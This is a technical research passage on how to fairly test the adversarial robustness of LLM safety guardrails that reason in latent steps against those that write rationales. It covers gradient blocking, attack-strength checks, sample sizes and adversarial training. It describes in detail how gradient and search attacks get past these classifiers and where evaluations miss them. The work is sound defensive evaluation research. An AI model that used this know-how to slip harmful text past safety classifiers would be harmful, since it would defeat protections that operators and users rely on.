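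REALGUARD has no such filter, but its stopping rule makes the number of latent steps an integer. If $s_k(x)$ is the score for "harmful" after $k$ steps, the guardrail's actual score is

$$s(x) = s_{K(x)}(x)$$

where $K(x)$ is the step at which it stops. Differentiating this treats $K(x)$ as a constant. Suppose the end-of-reasoning probability is 0.72 after the first step, just above the threshold of 0.7, that the score at that point is 0.4, and that a second step would bring it to −0.3. A small change of wording that lowers the probability to 0.69 would flip the label from harmful to safe. The gradient of $s_1$ contains no information about this, because it concerns only the score after one step.

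This probably affects a minority of texts in the 8-billion-parameter version, which averages 1.6 steps. An evaluator can also detect it easily, because the end-of-reasoning probability is a smooth function that can be examined directly.

Liu and colleagues block gradients from REALGUARD's explanation module to the latent states during training, while leaving the values of the states unchanged. This does not affect attacks on the safety label. But if an evaluator reused the training code to test whether an attacker could corrupt the explanations, the gradients would omit any influence that passed through the latent states.

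LR-GUARD avoids most of these problems because it has no recurrence, word filter or stopping rule. The break comes afterwards, when it writes its intermediate verdict. Because Islam and colleagues allow only two verdicts, an evaluator can account for both exactly:

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid x) = \sum_{w\,\in\,\{\text{safe, unsafe}\}} p(w\mid x)\;p(\text{harmful}\mid x, w)$$

LPG's recurrence raises fewer questions than CoLaGuard's, since its learned projection has an ordinary derivative and it always takes ten steps.

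### How written reasoning blocks gradients

The same formula describes an explicit-reasoning guardrail if $w$ stands for a whole rationale. But GuardReasoner-8B's rationales average about 269 tokens, so there are far too many possible rationales to sum over.

Suppose a guardrail writes one of two rationales before labeling a request. If it describes the request as dangerous, it then labels it "harmful" with probability 0.99. If it describes the request as fiction, that probability is 0.05. When the guardrail writes the first rationale 90% of the time, the overall probability of "harmful" is 0.896. If an attacker rewords the prompt so that the guardrail writes the first rationale only 40% of the time, the overall probability falls to 0.426. An evaluator who generated the first rationale and kept it fixed would still get 0.99 and conclude that the new wording had no effect.

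The gradient of the overall probability has one part for each route:

$$\nabla p(\text{harmful}\mid x) = \sum_r p(r\mid x)\,\nabla p(\text{harmful}\mid x,r) + \sum_r p(\text{harmful}\mid x,r)\,\nabla p(r\mid x)$$

Keeping a rationale $r$ fixed drops the second sum, which accounts for how the text changes what the guardrail writes. If the guardrail always writes the most likely word, its rationale changes in jumps as the input changes, so the gradient is shattered. If it samples words at random, the gradient is stochastic. A latent guardrail doesn't interrupt the gradient in these ways at every step, so an ordinary gradient attack is likely to work better on it even if both guardrails are equally easy to fool.

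Experiments on image models show how much this could matter. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes white-box attacks that altered pictures to make models answer questions about them wrongly. One attack targeted only the final answer, another also tried to change the written reasoning, and a third tried to make the model skip its reasoning and answer wrongly. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on questions it had answered correctly with written reasoning.

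| Model and benchmark | No reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer and rationale attack | Reasoning, skipping attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-7B, A-OKVQA | 0.76 | 16.06 | 29.06 | 2.87 |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 3.66 | 34.73 | 28.87 | 20.04 |
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 0.74 | 36.22 | 21.88 | 12.02 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 1.13 | 56.96 | 49.27 | 22.39 |

Under the answer attack, written reasoning seemed to give LLaVA an advantage of almost 56 points on ScienceQA. The skipping attack reduced that to 21 points. Across all the models and benchmarks tested, the skipping attack removed between 14% and 86% of the apparent advantage. Written reasoning therefore protected these models to some extent, but usually much less than it seemed to under the answer attack.

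When the answer attack succeeded, the written reasoning had also changed in at least 84% of cases, although the attack did not target it. This fits the idea that an attack must usually change the reasoning to change the answer, and that a loss based only on the answer gives little guidance on how to do so. But on MiniGPT4-7B, the attack that also targeted the reasoning was weaker than the one that targeted only the answer. The choice of loss can therefore greatly change the result in either direction.

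### Was the comparison with written reasoning fair?

Chen and colleagues provide sample code for attacking the latent text models. The code runs the question through the model, carries out the latent steps, and subtracts the correct answer's score from the score of a chosen wrong answer. It then backpropagates the gradient of this difference through every latent step to the prefix. It uses the model's raw scores instead of probabilities to avoid the zero gradients that come with extreme confidence.

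The paper does not describe an equivalent procedure for Llama-3.2-1B or the DeepSeek model, the two baselines that reason in words. It gives the same general objective for all the text models, but that objective depends on the probability of an answer, and these baselines generate reasoning text before they answer. The researchers might have scored the answer directly after the question, which would give an exact gradient, but for a model that answers without reasoning. Or they might have let the model write its reasoning, kept that text fixed and scored the answer after it.

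The second method would probably miss nearly everything, because in the swap tests the attack on Qwen3-0.6B worked almost entirely through its written reasoning.

Even against written reasoning, the attack more than halved Qwen3's accuracy. One reason may be that this kind of search uses gradients only to suggest replacement tokens, then tries a sample of the suggestions on the model. With bad gradients, it becomes closer to random search, which can still find successful prefixes. Chen and colleagues ran 30 rounds with 40 candidates each on the latent text models, or at most 1,200 candidates per question. Even if the written baselines got the same budget, the search may have needed longer to reach its full strength on them. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is no more robust merely because attacking it takes more time.

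The DeepSeek results show one of the warning signs. Lengthening the prefix from three tokens to five should help the attacker, but the model's accuracy rose from 60.67% to 61.44% on GSM8K and from 64.33% to 65.00% on SVAMP. It fell only on MultiArith, from 97.33% to 95.00%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and a longer prefix spreads the same number of candidates over more positions. Still, they suggest that the search did not use the extra tokens well. Llama does not show this sign, since its accuracy fell by about another five or six points on each benchmark with the longer prefix.

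The black-box test with irrelevant facts avoids the problem because it uses no gradients. The latent models still did worse, both on GSM8K and on other datasets. On SVAMP, CODI retained 16 points less of its accuracy than Llama, and CoLaR retained 41 points less than the DeepSeek model. On MultiArith, the gaps were 8 and 38 points. Blocked gradients therefore can't explain the whole difference between latent and written reasoning.

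Misleading gradients could explain part of the gap between Llama and CODI. On GSM8K, prefixes found with gradients and tailored to each question did about 11 points more damage to Llama than an irrelevant fact did, and 57 points more to CODI. Llama may resist short prefixes better, or its gradients may have guided the search much less well.

The black-box test is also biased, because every irrelevant fact in it contains a number, and CODI is particularly easy to mislead with numbers. The results support the conclusion that these latent models are easier to mislead, but they don't reliably measure how much easier.

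### Which way the errors push

Blocked gradients in written reasoning are probably the larger source of error in the evidence so far. They make the written baselines look more robust than they are, which exaggerates the disadvantage of latent reasoning. Running one standard gradient attack on both GuardReasoner and CoLaGuard would have the same effect. GuardReasoner chooses hundreds of words before its first label, and each choice can block gradients. CoLaGuard's latent steps include flat stretches and jumps, but some of the gradient always passes through its hidden state.

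A standard white-box test could rank a latent guardrail too low against one that reasons in words, but too high against one that labels text in a single forward pass, such as Llama Guard 3. CoLaGuard's word filter, REALGUARD's stopping rule and LR-GUARD's intermediate verdict could make the test miss attacks that would succeed against the latent guardrail, whereas Llama Guard 3 has no such intermediate step.

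Gradients are less reliable for text, whichever of these guardrails is attacked, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and the attacker has to replace whole tokens. Suppose moving an embedding a distance $d$ towards another word changes the score for "harmful" by $-0.5d + 0.6d^2$. The slope at the start is −0.5, so the replacement looks promising. A move of 0.1 would lower the score by 0.044, and an image attack could stop there. A text attack has to make the full replacement, and if the other word is at a distance of 1, that raises the score by 0.1.

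*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes gradient attacks on text as brittle for this reason, even with access to the model's gradients. When such an attack fails, the guardrail may be robust or the search may be too weak. To resolve the same ambiguity in chat models, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested attacks on cases where brute force had already found a working input, so any failure had to be due to the attack.

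## What a fair adaptive test would contain

A fair test would compare guardrails that differ only in how they reason, and attack each one with methods designed for it. Designing the attacks is the harder part. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Almost all the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences with well-known techniques. Most of the defences were no more robust than an undefended model. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks usually succeeded against defences that had stopped nearly all attacks in static or weaker tests.

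A common mistake in the thirteen papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no standard set of attacks can replace this adaptation, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it but is still easy to fool. They recommend starting with the simplest attack on the complete system, including its filters and thresholds, and adding complexity only where that attack fails. The attacker's objective also has to be chosen so that a better score means a stronger attack.

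One case from Tramèr and colleagues shows how much a test result can depend on a detail of the attack. The original evaluation of a defence that detected altered pictures used two attack objectives, one of which succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other more than 32%. Those objectives normally give results within a few points of each other, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that it left out a standard step of the attack. Their own attack then reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero without the detector flagging a single picture.

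### Guardrails that differ only in their reasoning

All the guardrails should start from the same base model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and be trained on the same examples. The table lists a possible set, with a latent-reasoning guardrail of six recurrent steps as the reference.

| Guardrail | Training | What a comparison with six recurrent steps would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass, labels only | Labels | Rationales and latent steps together |
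| Single-pass, rationales removed | Written rationales, shortened in stages until only the labels remain | The latent steps alone |
| Explicit-reasoning | Written rationales and labels throughout | Writing the reasons out |
| Recurrent latent, 2 or 12 steps | Rationales replaced in stages by latent steps | The number of repetitions |
| Parallel latent slots | Rationales replaced in stages by six learned input tokens | Feeding the hidden state back |

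The guardrail in the second row matters most for the argument that latent steps preserve what a model learns from rationales. If it resists attacks as well as the six-step guardrail does, the rationales help and the latent steps add nothing. Removing the latent steps from a trained CoLaGuard is a poor substitute, because that model never learned to work without them. For the same reason, the guardrails with 2 and 12 steps need separate training.

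LR-GUARD is the obvious design to adapt for the parallel slots. Using six slots and CoLaGuard's training loss would leave recurrence as the main difference from CoLaGuard. Copying LR-GUARD exactly would also change the number of slots, to 32, and the training method, because LR-GUARD learns from a teacher's hidden states.

The explicit-reasoning and latent guardrails also need the same amount of training. Sai and colleagues trained CoLaGuard on written rationales for three passes through the data, then for one pass at each of seven further stages. An explicit-reasoning guardrail taken from the end of the first phase would have had three passes, compared with ten for the latent guardrail, so it should be trained on written rationales for seven more.

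Training each of the seven guardrails three times takes 21 runs. A smaller dataset would make this feasible with little loss of accuracy. When Sai and colleagues increased CoLaGuard-8B's training data from 30,000 to 127,000 examples, its F1 rose by 1.12 points on prompts and 0.19 on responses. A first attempt could attack the public versions of CoLaGuard-8B and GuardReasoner-8B without new training, though GuardReasoner's extra training on borderline cases could explain any difference.

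### The same false-positive rate for every guardrail

A guardrail can look robust because it blocks too much. F1 doesn't show this, since very different guardrails can have the same score. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a guardrail that misses 1% of the harmful ones and blocks 21% of the harmless ones has an F1 of 90, as does one that misses 15% and blocks 3.9%. Attackers would get past the second much more easily, though it would annoy ordinary users much less.

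Evaluators can remove this difference by adjusting each guardrail's threshold, the probability of harm above which it flags a text, until all the guardrails wrongly flag the same share of harmless prompts, such as 5%. They should set the thresholds using prompts that appear nowhere else in the test, and keep the thresholds fixed during the attacks.

The harmless prompts should include some that look dangerous. Islam and colleagues give an example from XSTest, in which a student asks how not to "bomb" a test at school. XSTest contains 250 such safe prompts, which is too few to set a threshold precisely, because a measured block rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points. With 1,000 prompts, the margin would be about 1.4 points. Evaluators should report the block rate on these prompts separately, since a guardrail could block 5% of all harmless prompts but a third of those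 that look dangerous.

Once an explicit-reasoning guardrail has written that a request is dangerous, its probability of "harmful" is likely to be close to 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. Averaging the probability over several sampled rationales gives a more useful score, but each rationale adds to the running time.

### What counts as success, and what the attacker may spend

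An attack should count as successful only if the guardrail labels the altered text safe and the text keeps its harmful meaning. If 60% of the altered prompts get a safe label but half of those have lost their harmful meaning, the success rate is 30%. Evaluators should report all three figures, because an attack that mostly destroys the request exposes a different weakness from one that disguises it.

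A separate model can judge whether each attack text is still harmful, and people who don't know which guardrail was under attack can check a sample of its judgments. The attack must not have access to this judge during its search, or it may find texts that fool both the judge and the guardrail. The evaluators should use the same judge for every guardrail and finalize its rules before the attacks begin.

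Evaluators should run the attacks at three levels of access: with the guardrail's weights, with its probabilities, and with its decisions alone. They should also prepare attacks on one guardrail and try them on another, as someone attacking a private guardrail might.

Evaluators should state the budget at each level both as queries and as computing time, because the choice of measure can change which guardrail looks more robust. At the speeds Sai and colleagues measured, an hour on one processor allows about 10,500 queries to CoLaGuard-8B but only 820 to GuardReasoner-8B. An attacker with the weights and a fixed amount of hardware therefore gets about thirteen times as many attempts against the latent guardrail. An attacker limited to 1,000 messages through a chat service gets 1,000 attempts against either. A single success rate can't represent both situations, so evaluators should plot attack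 success against each kind of budget.

### Checking that the attack was strong enough

For latent guardrails, a sensible place to start is the gradient. If $s(x)$ is the score for "harmful" and $v$ is a direction in which the prompt's embeddings can move, then for a small distance $\eta$

$$\nabla s(x)\cdot v \approx \frac{s(x+\eta v)-s(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

The left side comes from differentiating through all the latent steps, and the right side from running the guardrail twice. If moving by 0.01 in each direction gives scores of 0.803 and 0.797, the slope is 0.3. A computed gradient of zero would then mean that the attack code blocks the gradient somewhere, perhaps between two latent steps. Evaluators should run this check in high precision. Sai and colleagues trained CoLaGuard in bfloat16, a compact number format in which neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding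 error could exceed the difference between the two scores.

This check can't detect a flat stretch, or a written rationale that changes only when a whole word changes. Evaluators should therefore also make a few hundred random token replacements and compare each change in score with the change the gradient predicted. If the two are unrelated, the gradient can't guide the attack.

A fair test would also include a search that uses no gradients, as a check on the gradient attack. If the search succeeds more often, the gradient attack may not be working properly, though this is a weaker warning sign for text than for images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends combining the results of different attacks input by input, so that a prompt counts as a failure if any attack gets it past the guardrail. Suppose the gradient attack succeeds on 120 of 300 prompts and the search succeeds on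 105, with 45 in common. The guardrail has failed on 180 prompts, or 60%, whereas reporting only the better attack would give 40%.

Success should also rise with the budget. If doubling the length of the search still produces more successes, the attack was stopped too early and the measured robustness is too high. An attack with no limit on changes should always succeed, which evaluators can test by dropping the requirement that the text remain harmful. Many harmless texts get a safe label, so an attack that can't find one has a technical fault. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) presents six automatic indicators of such faults in gradient attacks, tested on more than 15 models.

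A more demanding check is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each picture, they kept the network's internal features but trained a new final layer to give one label to slightly altered copies of the picture and another to copies altered as much as the rules allowed. Every picture then had a known adversarial version, so an attack that found none was too weak to support any claim of robustness. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

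A version for guardrails could use prompts with a few replaced words and prompts with many. The new final layer would read the hidden state just before the label, so the attack would have to work through the latent steps or the written rationale to reach it. This would show whether the attack is equally strong against the latent and explicit guardrails. If it finds the planted weakness in 95% of prompts for the latent guardrail and 50% for the explicit one, a lower success rate against the explicit guardrail in the main test is poor evidence of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a random search on each modified classifier to make sure the planted weakness was not too easy to find.

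Finally, evaluators should repeat successful attacks with the latent vectors frozen at their values for the original prompt. If the attacks still work, they mostly bypass the latent steps, and evaluators should run another attack that targets those steps before concluding that the steps are robust. If freezing the vectors stops the attacks, the main test has already covered attacks that work through the latent steps.

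### How many prompts the test needs

If an attack succeeds on half of $n$ prompts, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}$$

With 300 prompts, the margin of error is 5.7 percentage points. If evaluators attack two guardrails with separate sets of 300, the margin for the difference between them is $\sqrt2$ times as large, or 8.0 points, so a seven-point difference would be inconclusive.

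Testing both guardrails on the same prompts helps because some requests are easier to disguise than others, whichever guardrail is used. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Explicit guardrail fooled | Explicit guardrail not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Latent guardrail fooled | 124 | 41 |
| Latent guardrail not fooled | 20 | 115 |

The attack succeeds on 165 prompts (55%) against the latent guardrail and 144 (48%) against the explicit one. The 239 prompts with the same result for both don't affect the difference, which comes entirely from the other 61. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts where the guardrails disagree, the margin is

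$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

This gives 5.0 points, so the plausible range for the difference is 2 to 12. With separate prompts it would be −1 to 15. The gain depends on how often the guardrails disagree. The next table shows this for two guardrails that are each fooled half the time.

| Prompts on which the guardrails disagree | Margin with 300 prompts | Prompts needed for a margin of 2.5 points |
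|---|---|---|
| 50% (as if unrelated) | ±8.0 | 3,073 |
| 30% | ±6.2 | 1,844 |
| 20% | ±5.1 | 1,229 |
| 10% | ±3.6 | 615 |

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Adversarial collections often contain several disguised versions of one request, which tend to succeed or fail together. If 300 prompts were really 60 requests in five versions each, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions, they would give about as much precision as 100 independent prompts. The margin of error for one guardrail would grow from 5.7 to 9.8 points.

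Results also vary between attack runs and between training runs. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Llama's accuracy under the five-token attack on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 5.55 points across three runs. Repeating each attack averages out some of this variation. Training is harder to repeat, but without several training runs the test compares two particular models rather than two ways of reasoning. If training runs had a standard deviation of 3 points, three runs of each guardrail would leave an uncertainty of at least 4.8 points in the difference, however many prompts the evaluators used.

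### Results that would favour each position

The table shows what each position predicts if the attacks pass the checks above. "About equal" means the whole plausible range lies within 5 points of zero.

| Comparison | Latent reasoning is more robust | Latent reasoning is less robust | It makes little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps against single-pass, labels only | Fewer attacks succeed with six steps | More succeed | About equal |
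| Six steps against single-pass, rationales removed | Fewer succeed if the steps themselves help; about equal if only the rationales do | More succeed | About equal |
| Six steps against explicit reasoning | About equal, or fewer succeed | More succeed, even without gradients | About equal |
| From 2 to 12 recurrent steps | Success falls | Success rises | No clear trend |
| Recurrent steps against parallel slots | Fewer succeed with recurrence if the repetition helps | More succeed with recurrence if the repetition amplifies attacks | About equal |
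| Attacked prompts, with latent vectors replaced by average ones | More attacks succeed | Fewer succeed | Little change |

The predictions in the first two columns can both come true, because supporters of the two positions often compare latent reasoning with different baselines. If attacks succeeded on 60% of prompts with the label-only guardrail, 50% with six latent steps and 35% with written reasoning, latent reasoning would be more robust than the label-only guardrail but less robust than written reasoning. An operator who can't wait four seconds per message would care mostly about the comparison with the label-only guardrail.

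Supporting the claim of little difference takes more data than supporting either of the other claims. With 300 prompts and 20% disagreement, the margin is 5.1 points, so even if the two guardrails had identical success rates, the plausible range would extend beyond 5 points on both sides. Failing to find a difference with 300 prompts therefore shouldn't count as evidence of little difference. About 1,230 prompts would bring the margin down to 2.5 points, ignoring variation between training runs.

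The last row is the least reliable, because averaged vectors may be unlike anything the guardrail received in training. Evaluators should make the same replacement on ordinary prompts and interpret the result under attack only if accuracy on those prompts stays close to normal.

### Training against the attacks

If latent guardrails turn out to be vulnerable, the best-supported remedy is adversarial training. In place of an ordinary example $x$ with label $y$, the guardrail learns from the hardest allowed rewording of it:

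$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x', y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the guardrail's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is its training loss, and $S(x)$ is the set of rewordings of $x$ that keep its meaning. An attack carries out the inner maximisation, and its gradients would pass through all the latent steps. The guardrail would then learn to produce latent vectors that lead to the right label even for a hostile text.

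The evidence on adversarial training comes from image classifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that adversarial training and its variants were the only defences without a formal proof that had held up over time. But adversarial training works only as well as the attack that generates its examples. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that combined it with another technique were less robust than adversarial training alone, because they were trained on examples from a weak attack. A latent guardrail could have the same problem if the training attack treated a variable number of steps as fixed, or if its gradients stopped at the first latent step.

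The main difficulty is the amount of computation. In the arithmetic experiments, Chen and colleagues tried up to 1,200 candidate prefixes per question. Trying 1,200 for each of the 127,544 examples in GuardReasoner's training data would require about 153 million evaluations. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured, these would take one processor about 104 days for CoLaGuard-8B and 1,400 days for GuardReasoner-8B. Latent reasoning could therefore have an indirect advantage, because a defender can do far more adversarial training in the same time with a faster guardrail. To compare the two designs fairly, evaluators should report results with equal numbers of adversarial examples as well as with equal computing time.

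Attacking the embeddings directly would take much less compute. Ten gradient steps would multiply the compute per training example by roughly eleven, instead of by more than a thousand. But most of the resulting vectors correspond to no text, so training may use the guardrail's capacity on inputs that no attacker can send. Perturbing the latent vectors has the same problem. A defender could use embedding attacks for most examples and real rewordings for the rest, then test whether the embedding attacks affected robustness to attacks on text.

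Adversarial training can also reduce ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which it lowered a very small equilibrium model's accuracy on clean pictures from 78% to 55%. In their own experiments, adversarially trained equilibrium models needed more solver steps to settle. A guardrail fixed at six steps might therefore need retraining with a larger number, which would reduce its speed advantage.

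A guardrail that lost accuracy would probably miss more harmful requests or block more harmless ones. After adversarial training, defenders would have to reset its threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. Otherwise, the guardrail might seem more robust only because it had become stricter. They should also test it with kinds of attack not used in training, since a model can learn to resist one attack without becoming harder to fool in general.
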